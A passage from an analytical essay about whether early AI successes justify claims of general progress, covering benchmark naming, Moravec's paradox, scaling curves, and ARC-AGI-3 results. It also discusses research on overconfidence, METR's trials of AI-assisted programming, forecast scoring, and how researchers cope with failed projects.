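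McDermott's example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He has assumed what he ought to demonstrate, and may mislead himself more than anyone else. In the passage Mitchell quotes, McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead, to test whether the researcher could still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding.

STUDENT does badly on this test. Renamed G0034, the program turns certain sentences about quantities into equations and solves them. That is a respectable achievement, but few people who read this description would then expect computers to hold conversations. The test is still fair to machines, because if G0034 could answer any sensible question about any text, people would soon start using the word "understand" without help from its author.

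Mitchell extended the point from programs to benchmarks, which researchers tend to name after the skill they hope to measure. Her examples include three language tests whose names contain "question answering", "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" respectively. By 2021 the best programs had beaten the human scores on all three, and one headline was that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The human scores typically came from crowd workers, and the tests measured very limited versions of the skills they were named after.

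Many such tests also allow shortcuts. Suppose a test asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and most of the contradictory sentences contain the word "not". A program that only looks for "not" will score well. It will fail on sentences from other sources, but no one could predict this from the score or the benchmark's name.

One defence of these words is that they are only shorthand. IBM's scientists knew that their question-answering system Watson did not read as people do, even when an IBM executive said that it could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Mitchell replies that the shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think. The first claim is easy to believe, given the headlines. She supports the second with telling quotations but no experiment, so it is hard to know how much a name affects someone who works with the system every day.

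### Why easy tasks misled researchers

Researchers also misjudged which tasks were difficult. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This observation is called Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving rely on abilities that evolved over a billion years and work mostly outside awareness, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and small addition that people notice because they do it consciously.

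Anyone who looked for the ingredients of intelligence in their own mind would therefore find reasoning and overlook the rest. Herbert Simon maintained that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. As late as 2016, Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in neural networks, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, now or in the near future. Mitchell thinks he vastly underestimated what goes on in that second. Evans's puzzles also show that a task people find easy can be hard to program. A child can solve them, but the psychologist Rudolf Arnheim, quoted by Dreyfus, was shocked to learn that Evans had needed one of the most complex programs ever written.

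The paradox affects how much a single success should count as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a new method has a 20 per cent chance of being general, meaning it would extend to most other tasks. The method then succeeds at chess. How much the observer should raise that estimate depends on how often a narrow method, one that works only on chess, would also have succeeded.

| Chance that a general method succeeds | Chance that a narrow method succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the method is general, after the success |
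|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |

Chess demands a lot of intelligence from people, so observers assumed that a narrow program was very unlikely to master it. Deep Blue mastered it by searching enormous numbers of positions, aided by extensive chess knowledge that was useless for anything else. Its victory was a real achievement, but it should have changed opinions about general intelligence only a little.

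### When larger versions keep improving

The continuity premise can also be true, and researchers can sometimes test it by measurement. In 1972 Dreyfus asked for such a measurement of Ross Quillian's program, which stored the meanings of words in a network of links and held 50 to 60 definitions. Minsky estimated that the program contained a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would take about a million. Dreyfus wanted to know whether the stored data grew in proportion to the number of words or exponentially. Exponential growth would have ruled out the whole approach, but nobody could tell him which it was.

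Language models provide better evidence of general progress. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and it learned by predicting the next word of a text. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and nearly the same design. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, generally better than smaller versions of it. That year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data and computation. The curve held over several orders of magnitude, so researchers could use small models to estimate a large model's error before training it.

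A series of larger models that follow the same curve is much stronger evidence than one success, because each model could have missed it. GPT-3 is also an awkward case for critics of the inference that one success is a first step towards general AI. Mitchell lists three systems that people had hailed as such steps: Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. The first two led to no general system. GPT-3's successors write software, hold conversations and prove theorems, so the people who called it a step towards general intelligence now look at least partly right.

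Dreyfus was similarly unlucky in criticising perceptrons, because their descendants, neural networks, now transcribe speech routinely. He considered enthusiasm for perceptrons "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". In 1963 Frank Rosenblatt had announced a machine, due that autumn, that would listen to any conversation and type it out like a secretary, but no such machine appeared. Minsky and Papert, whom Dreyfus cites, found that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems and deteriorated rapidly as the tasks became harder. The later success does not make the 1963 inference sound. Performance that collapses on harder tasks is evidence against continuous progress from simple tasks to hard ones, and the later success depended on training methods that nobody had in 1963.

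The reply based on language models has two gaps. The curve measures error in predicting text, and it takes separate evidence to show that lower error brings any particular ability. Recent gains have also come from more than size. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes its newest model to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The trend from GPT-3 to Astra therefore partly reflects new ideas and larger budgets, and it will continue only if laboratories keep finding both. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Mitchell quotes, suspected in 2019 that the steady growth of computing power had long made researchers feel they were making progress when they may not have been.

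### What has changed since Mitchell wrote

Several of Mitchell's examples from 2021 are now out of date. She listed conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to build than expected, but chatbots now hold fluent conversations with hundreds of millions of people. She also described transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, as an unsolved problem. Language models now handle many tasks they were not specifically trained for, though not reliably.

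Her main example, the self-driving car, is only partly out of date. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some cities, but not everywhere that a person could drive. A robot that can do household chores, also on her list, is still not an ordinary product.

She also criticised the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, and cited a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, that networks then had only billions, and that "the hardware people" would fix this. Networks with a trillion or more parameters now exist, and they answer questions about long documents well. McDermott's test should be applied to the claim that they understand those documents. But systems without bodies have since done research-level mathematics, so a body is evidently not necessary for everything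 that people count as intelligence.

AI's record fits Moravec's paradox only loosely. Household chores remain hard for machines, as Moravec would have expected. But people also converse without much thought, and Mitchell put conversation among the hardest challenges for machines shortly before they became good at it. The paradox explains past misjudgements better than it predicts which task machines will master next.

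### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, can be used to test the whole inference because its designers set out to measure something close to general ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. The best AI system at the time of release scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark.

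In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

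| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is very large, and it supports a claim about progress because every provider's model faces the same minimal interface. The cause of the gain is not clear from the scores, and could include practice on similar games. Some of the benchmark's games are public, so a laboratory could train a model on the general format even though the scores come from a separate set.

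The 99.9 per cent score supports the claim that Astra can do almost everything on this test when it uses its own memory features. It is the best of six results, but the other five are within about three points, so luck made little difference. The score does not measure improvement over models tested in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, spread widely even though Sol was tested in the standard harness. TNW had published the comparison too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still an impressive improvement.

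The model and the games were the same in both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 must come from how the harness handles memory. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. Apparently it could work out most of the games but often lost track of what it had worked out. One can see this as a serious gap in the model or a nuisance that engineers have already fixed. ARC Prize leans towards the first view because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the standard harness.

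A less famous figure is better evidence for the path premise. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won, and brute-force search programs still do. So a crude narrow method would rarely produce this result, though one can win at chess. However, the comparison group was about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and they had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could refer back to its earlier work.

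In its notes, Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program for navigation, others for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize writes that once such a system "understands" a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person, putting the word in quotation marks as Bobrow had. This time the word passes McDermott's test fairly well. A system called G0034 would still build a model of an unfamiliar game, predict what its actions will do and plan accordingly, which is much of what people mean by understanding a game.

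ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards. Its reason, which concerns the continuity premise, is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Much of the real world is not like that, so a score on these games cannot show how Astra would do there.

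### Questions to ask of an extrapolation

An extrapolation from one success to general progress is sound or fallacious depending on the answers to a few questions:

- What did the system do, in words that do not already assume the ability in question?
- How often would a narrow method have achieved the same result? For chess the answer turned out to be "often", and for efficient play in unfamiliar games it is probably "rarely".
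- Did the designers choose the task because it suited their method, as Bobrow chose algebra, or has the method also worked on tasks that other people picked?
- Does the claim rest on one result or on a series, and did anyone predict the later results from the earlier ones?
- How do the remaining tasks differ from those already solved, and has anyone tried a sample of them? After ARC-AGI-3, a useful sample would include tasks with an element of chance, no fixed goal, or other people who change their plans.

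## Overconfidence after early success

Success changes how people judge themselves as well as their methods. A researcher whose first experiment works may conclude that she understands the problem, and then trust her next result before anyone has checked it. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychology and finance. The best evidence from AI work addresses the narrower question of how much people think AI tools speed up their own work.

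### Beginners and their first theories

A few successes can suggest a theory, but they are too few to test it. Sanchez and Dunning (2018) studied this process in the laboratory in *Overconfidence among beginners*. In four of their six studies, participants learned to make a judgement from several probabilistic clues. For example, they diagnosed "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms that made a disease more likely but did not prove it.

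The participants' confidence was modest at first, but after a few cases it rose quickly past their accuracy, into what Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". The researchers attributed the bubble to exuberant, error-filled theories that participants formed almost at once. Later cases contradicted parts of these theories, and participants revised them. Their confidence then levelled off for a while as their accuracy slowly improved, but later their confidence began to climb again.

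Such a theory can easily start from a coincidence. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and glowing eyes have nothing to do with it. There is still a one in eight chance that the first three patients with glowing eyes all have the disease. Someone watching six symptoms has several chances to see such a coincidence, and after three patients it looks the same as a real rule.

The other two studies looked at knowledge of personal finance. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older adults and rose again late in life, while actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily with age. Surveys of scientific knowledge show a similar pattern, according to a researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*. The gap between confidence and knowledge appeared among people with intermediate knowledge, while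 those who knew almost nothing were not especially overconfident.

Although AI researchers are not beginners in this sense, everyone is inexperienced with a new method at first, including people who have spent thirty years in the field. Its first results quickly lead them to theories about why it works. Sanchez and Dunning did not test scientists, but if the laboratory pattern carries over, a researcher's confidence in a new method is least reliable shortly after the first successes.

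### Taking credit for success

People can also learn the wrong thing from an accurate record. Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, built a mathematical model of a stock trader who learns how good he is from his successes and failures. His one bias is that he takes too much credit when he succeeds. In the model, his overconfidence grows early in his career and later shrinks as he comes to recognise his real ability.

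A simplified version with invented numbers shows why overconfidence rises and then falls. Suppose that skilled traders succeed 70 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 50 per cent. A success should then multiply the odds that a trader is skilled by 1.4 (70 divided by 50), and a failure by 0.6 (30 divided by 50). Suppose also that an unskilled trader starts with even odds that he is skilled and succeeds exactly half the time. He adjusts the odds correctly after each failure, but multiplies them by 1.6 instead of 1.4 after each success.

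| Record so far | Correct belief that he is skilled | His belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 1 failure | 46% | 49% | 3 points |
| 10 successes, 10 failures | 15% | 40% | 25 points |
| 100 successes, 100 failures | about 0% | 2% | 2 points |

The bias does the most damage after he has had enough successes to inflate his opinion of himself but before he has had enough failures to bring it down. A slightly stronger bias would never correct itself. If he multiplied the odds that he is skilled by 1.7 after a success, each success paired with a failure would raise those odds by 2 per cent, and he would become more and more certain of a skill he does not have.

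A trader can make hundreds of trades in a year, but a researcher who runs large experiments may get only a few clear results, so she could spend much of her career in the part of the table where the gap is large. This is an inference from a model of traders, and research differs from trading in many ways. For example, colleagues criticise a researcher's explanation of her success.

*Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Jin and Odean, 2021) provides experimental evidence of a related bias. Investors judged their ability by the gains and losses on shares they had already sold, instead of by how their whole portfolio had done. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit called the disposition effect. Their completed sales then look good, while most of their losses are in shares they still hold and do not count. Researchers would be doing something similar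 if they published the projects that worked and described the others as unfinished.

### The planning fallacy

Completion times are a convenient test of whether experience corrects confidence, because everyone has finished many tasks before. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that your own project will go as planned, even though you know that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then.

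Although most of the predicted dates were too early, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor could therefore have used the predictions to estimate which students would finish first.

The students may only have meant to say when they hoped to finish. To check this, Buehler and colleagues asked a second group how certain they were of finishing a coursework project by the date they had given. The average answer was 74 per cent, but 37 per cent of the projects were done in time. For tasks outside university, such as mending a bicycle, the figures were 70 and 43 per cent. These students overestimated their speed and were also too sure of their estimates, which are separate forms of overconfidence.

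In a third study, students thought aloud while making their forecasts. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for the project, 7 per cent were about past experience and 3 per cent were about what might go wrong. The researchers then asked each student to explain an earlier project that had run late, along with one of a friend's. As the researchers had expected, students blamed their own delays on outside, temporary causes that did not apply to the next project. Someone who blames a broken printer for last month's delay, for example, can still expect to meet next month's deadline.

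The fallacy also appears fairly simple to correct. When Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the prediction they were making, the optimistic bias disappeared. People predicting how long someone else would take used past experience more readily, but overestimated the time. A colleague's forecast might therefore help correct one's own, although it can be too pessimistic.

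### Are these findings statistical artefacts?

Some well-known evidence of overconfidence may be partly an illusion. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students with the lowest test scores greatly overestimated how well they had done, while the best students judged their results more accurately. They argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to see that they lack it. Critics of this Dunning–Kruger effect have objected that random error alone can produce the same pattern.

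Suppose everyone in a class is equally good and expects to score 50, but luck gives some students 40 and others 60. If a psychologist sorts them by score, the bottom group will seem to have overestimated themselves by 10 points and the top group to have underestimated themselves by 10. This pattern appears even though nobody misjudged their ability, because the psychologist used the same luck-affected score to sort the students and to measure their error.

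*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) added a second mechanism. Marks cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a student who deserves 97 has more room to guess too low than too high, and a very weak student has more room to guess too high. Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their mark halfway through a statistics exam, with a bonus point for a prediction within three marks. A model containing only the true mark, random error and the limits of the scale reproduced the Dunning–Kruger curve almost perfectly. They concluded that the effect needs no psychological explanation.

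That conclusion is stronger than their data support. A model without psychology can fit the curve even if psychology contributes to it, and only 14 per cent of the marks were above 60, so the model had few high marks to fit. The method also doesn't measure whether the class as a whole was overconfident, because the researchers shifted each year's predictions until their average matched the average mark. Before that shift, students' predictions were slightly lower than their marks in three of the four years. They overestimated only in 2017, by about 5 marks, when the exam was unusually hard or the class less motivated. Moore and Healy would expect overestimation on a hard test.

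The more careful of the two tests described here, *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured skill on one set of trials and errors of self-assessment on another, so that one lucky score could not affect both measures. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, but this was overwhelmingly because they performed worse. Poor insight into their own performance played almost no part. Dunning replied briefly to such critics in Patton and Dunning's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), the transcript of a talk and conversation. He said that there are established ways to correct for statistical noise and that other researchers have examined the effect with them in mind.

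The objection is a good reason to doubt the popular idea that incompetent people are uniquely unaware of their incompetence, but it weakens the evidence on early success much less. Sanchez and Dunning tracked how average confidence and average accuracy changed with practice, and Buehler and colleagues compared average predictions with average results. Neither comparison depends on sorting people by a noisy score, and random errors in both directions largely cancel in an average. Noise also can't easily explain the finding that most people's theses run late.

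### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR ran the most direct test in AI work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

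The programmers had defined each task before the coin toss, so AI could not look useful just because it led them to choose easier work or write longer code. Becker and colleagues compared the average time in the two conditions, adjusting for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. They also asked experts in machine learning and economics to predict the result, and asked the programmers to estimate it after the study.

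| | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The measurement is imprecise because it covers only 16 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so the slowdown may have been slight. But even the low end is 22 percentage points away from the programmers' own estimate afterwards.

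The programmers' second estimate is more revealing than their forecast, since people often misjudge new tools. Using the tools on their own projects moved their estimate by only four points. One plausible reason is that nobody does the same task twice. A programmer sees the AI produce a page of code in seconds, but she never sees how long the task would have taken without it, and the minutes she spends correcting the code are easy to forget.

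Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown, including the high standards of the projects and the programmers' limited practice with the tools. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. Many of the likely causes were specific to this setting, so programmers new to a project might well have saved time in 2025. The trial does not prove that early success caused the misjudgement, because nobody recorded how the programmers' first attempts with AI had gone.

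### The follow-up

The models in that trial are now old. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it the following February. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new programmers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, though their intervals include no effect.

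METR considers these data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand, and one participant finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Another problem was that people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

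Withheld tasks can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on three of them and doesn't affect the other seven. AI saves her 15 per cent of her time over all ten tasks. If she withholds those three from the experiment because she can't bear to do them without AI, the experiment will measure no saving.

For this reason METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. Both conclusions are reasonable, but programmers withheld the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and the first trial had shown that such expectations can be badly wrong, so the size of the benefit the estimates missed is unknown. The second experiment does show that the 19 per cent slowdown should not be used as an estimate for current tools.

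### Speed and value

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they bring back the problem of self-assessment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, by what factor AI tools increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3, meaning the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2.

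Gains in speed and value can differ widely even if nobody makes a mistake, because people do more of a task when it takes less time. Suppose a researcher used to spend a month on one analysis. With AI, she finishes it in three weeks and spends the fourth building interactive charts that would have taken her two months by hand. Her month's output would have taken three months without AI, so her speed has tripled. If the charts are worth a tenth as much to the project as the analysis, the value of her month's work has risen by 10 per cent. METR regards value as closer to what matters for the pace of AI research, but harder to estimate.

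The answers for value may still be too high. Seven respondents claimed a factor of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey covered other people and other work, so both results could be right, but a remembered gain of 30 per cent deserves some suspicion because the programmers in the trial misremembered the effect on their own work.

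METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations:

- The staff know about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, and have lowered their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about the gap and have lowered their estimates too far.
- Their work contains a different mix of tasks from other people's.
- They have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI would add the most value.

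METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which is appealing because it would mean that learning about a bias reduces it. But the survey can't distinguish it from the second, because both predict low answers and they differ only in the true uplift, which nobody measured. To choose between them, METR would have to time its own staff on randomly assigned work. Under the last two explanations, METR's employees really do gain less, so their answers might be accurate.

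### The pace of work at Anthropic

AI companies have the same difficulty judging their own speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described progress as "drastically faster". The same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and reported in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI.

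Both statements can be true. If progress became 60 per cent faster, a year's work would take seven and a half months. Many people would call that drastic, but it is less than a doubling. The system card also addresses the cause of the speedup. Progress can speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people, and none of that increase is attributable to AI. A few good months would not count as sustained.

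When individuals work faster, the project as a whole also speeds up by less than they do. Suppose that writing code takes up 40 per cent of a research project, and the rest goes on waiting for training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the project takes 68 per cent of its former time, so it runs about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would still take 60 per cent of its former time and run about 1.7 times as fast. Someone who mainly writes code would truthfully report an enormous change, even though the company's rate of progress had not doubled.

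The system card is the better guide to how much AI has accelerated research, because it sets a threshold that Anthropic could have found it had crossed. It is a weak guide to smaller effects, since anything from no acceleration to a great deal could fall short of a doubling. Anthropic was also judging itself in both cases. METR has criticised the staff surveys that Anthropic used for some earlier models. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR suspects that respondents count the time their present tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have done without it. That would inflate the result in the same way as the interactive charts.

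### Scoring forecasts

People can more easily compare feeling with measurement if they write down a probability before they know the answer. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, where a claim that turns out true counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means being completely certain and wrong every time.

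Suppose a researcher announces ten results over two years, each with 90 per cent confidence that it will pass an independent check, and five pass. Each result that passes adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to her total, and each that fails adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The total is 4.10, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.41, where lower is better. If she had said 50 per cent every time, as for a coin toss, each result would have added 0.25 whatever happened, and she would have had a better score of 0.25.

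Because the differences are squared, she gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes a result has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 90 per cent. Her score also improves if she can tell good results from bad ones. Had she given 90 per cent to the five that survived and 10 per cent to the five that collapsed, she would have scored 0.01. Saying 50 per cent every time would have been well calibrated, since half the results survived, but it would not have helped anyone decide which result to build on.

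Ten forecasts can reveal only severe overconfidence. If a researcher's 90 per cent claims really are true 90 per cent of the time, five or fewer out of ten will turn out true in about one in 600 such sets, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a result that poor. Eight or fewer will turn out true about a quarter of the time, which is too often for that result to show overconfidence. These odds assume that the claims are independent, which they are not if all ten rely on the same scoring script.

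A forecast also has to be specific enough for a colleague to score. "The gain will be at least five points when someone else repeats the run with ten new seeds, by 1 March" is specific enough, while "This method is promising" is too vague. A researcher can assign a probability to the specific forecast in a minute.

Keeping a record of results may not be enough by itself to correct overconfidence. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 tournament chess players, who had competed for an average of almost 19 years. Every player has a public rating, calculated from results. The best players were well calibrated, but on average players claimed to be 89 points better than their rating, which amounts to expecting about 63 per cent of the points against an equally rated opponent. A year later, only 11 per cent of the overconfident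 players had reached the rating they claimed.

Chess ratings measure how well people play, and players aren't penalised for misjudging their own rating. A Brier score measures how accurate people's probability estimates are, so it might work better against overconfidence. But *Unskilled and optimistic* describes research in which football fans remained too optimistic about their own team even though they learned every week whether their predictions were right. An experiment by Buehler and colleagues suggests that people may also need to apply past results to each new prediction, since students became realistic when they had to make that connection. A researcher could do this by checking how many of her earlier 90 per cent claims turned out to be right before she writes down the next one. If only five out of ten did, she needs a specific reason to go much above 50 per cent this time.

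## How failure affects researchers

To learn from a failed project, a researcher has to think about why it failed, which is often unpleasant. Distress might lead her to look for an explanation or to avoid the subject. The research on this question covers scientists and engineers outside AI and relies mostly on their own accounts of what they felt and learned.

### Grief over failed projects

Most results do not make scientists unhappy. In *Scientific experiments beyond surprise and beauty*, Kozlov (2023) asked 61 experimental researchers, mostly biologists and physicists, how often they felt various emotions on first seeing the full results of an experiment. They most often felt curiosity and a sense of intellectual challenge. Happiness was also common, and sadness was infrequent. But the question covered both good and bad results, and one bad result is easier to bear than the end of a project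 that has taken years.

Shepherd, Patzelt and Wolfe (2011), in *Moving forward from project failure*, surveyed 257 scientists at German institutions, in fields such as pharmacy and zoology. They asked what the scientists felt they had learned from a failed project, how bad they felt about it, and how they coped. Fradera (2012), in *Too much focus on 'learning from failure' can make us unhappy*, describes three approaches to coping. Some scientists dwelt on the loss, and agreed that they often went over the events leading up to the failure. Others kept their minds busy with something else. The third approach was to alternate deliberately between the two.

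| Way of coping | Reported learning | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Dwelling on the loss | More | Low at first, high later |
| Turning away from it | No extra learning | Lower |
| Alternating | More | Declined with time |

Fradera's explanation is that dwelling on a failure begins as useful reflection and later turns into rumination. A researcher whose new training method has failed a retest may need a few days to find out where the original gain came from. After that, going over the same events will probably teach her little and make her feel worse. If she works on something else for a while, she can stop thinking about the problem all the time and still come back to it later.

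The survey cannot show that any way of coping caused these differences, because the scientists were not assigned one. People who find failures instructive may choose to think about them more. Negative emotions were also associated with weaker commitment to the employer, so a study that measured only learning would overstate the benefit of dwelling on the loss.

*Grief over entrepreneurial failures* (Shepherd, Williams and colleagues, 2016) quotes at length from interviews with seven scientists and engineers, conducted before the survey. One of them, a biologist, had spent a year and a half studying how a gene affects the insects that eat a plant, but all the graphs looked the same. The team rejected its hypothesis and had to go back almost two years. The biologist described being out of energy after such results, whereas after a good one "everything is on fire".

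A theoretical physicist whose calculations did not fit the experimental data kept working the same hours but with less drive. He was furious and began to doubt whether the work made sense, yet he also considered it "pretty normal that some things do not work out". In the survey, scientists who thought their organisation treated failure as normal felt less bad about it, but the physicist's case suggests that believing failure is normal does not remove the distress.

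Shepherd and his co-authors attribute the grief to losing what a project gives people besides a result: a sense of competence, some control over their work, and colleagues they feel close to. One aerospace engineer won a contract against several other research groups, then missed its milestones. He felt this as a personal failure and feared for his reputation and his institute's funding. After the failure of another project, which had employed about 200 people, almost the whole team left the firm within a year, presumably taking what they had learned with them.

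### Quick and slow endings

Managers usually want to end a failing project quickly so that its staff can do something more useful. *How Does Project Termination Impact Project Team Members?* (Shepherd, Patzelt and colleagues, 2014) draws on 28 interviews about eight projects that a large German technology company had ended. The engineers were upset mainly by delays in ending the projects, which one called "creeping death". But their negative emotions prompted them to make sense of what had gone wrong, and the delays gave them time to write down the lessons.

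*Emotions and learning from terminated R&D projects* (Warnecke, 2013), a dissertation, describes how two projects ended. At a project called Alpha, the minutes of a January meeting referred to a "soft landing", in which work would slowly wind down. By March the plan was a "hard landing", which took until September to carry out. An engineer on the project said it was painful that three years of stressful effort suddenly no longer mattered. By contrast, the leader of Boron, a project that ended abruptly, had a new assignment within two hours. He spent that night thinking about the new project, and said he would run it exactly as he had run Boron.

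Warnecke based his main comparison on four of the eight projects:

| Project | Subsidiary | Budget | Ending | Negative emotions | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | A | $30 million | Slow | High | High |
| Argon | A | $140 million | Slow | High | High |
| Bravo | B | $0.75 million | Quick | Low | Fairly low |
| Boron | B | $16 million | Quick | Mostly low | Fairly low |

Both slow endings happened in one subsidiary and both quick ones in another, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of speed from other differences between the subsidiaries, including how their managers regarded failure. The slow projects were also larger. Bravo had taken only about three person-months of work, a small loss, and Boron was a plan to set up a new factory. Warnecke chose these four projects because everyone on a team had learned a lot or everyone had learned little, and he left out the four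 teams with mixed results. On one of those teams, an engineer who felt little distress still learned a great deal, so distress is evidently not necessary for learning.

The meaning of "learning" is also uncertain. Two researchers rated it from what people said in interviews, and some of the lessons were practical. Argon's leader, for example, had discovered weaknesses in how the company calculated the cost of its products. Alpha's leader, whose learning was also rated high, said he had learned that he could not really influence a project's success and should protect himself by keeping his distance. That lesson may be true, but it could make him a worse leader. The study did not test whether the lessons were correct or improved anyone's next project.

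In *how engineers learn from failure and how were a weird bunch*, Brady reads the two studies as showing that scientists grieve for the result they did not get, while engineers mind only when they cannot get on with engineering. The earlier interviews do not fit this well. The aerospace engineer took his missed milestones as a personal failure, and the leader of the 200-person project said that its failure "hurt me as an engineer". How much people had put into a project, and what they could do next, may matter more than their profession.

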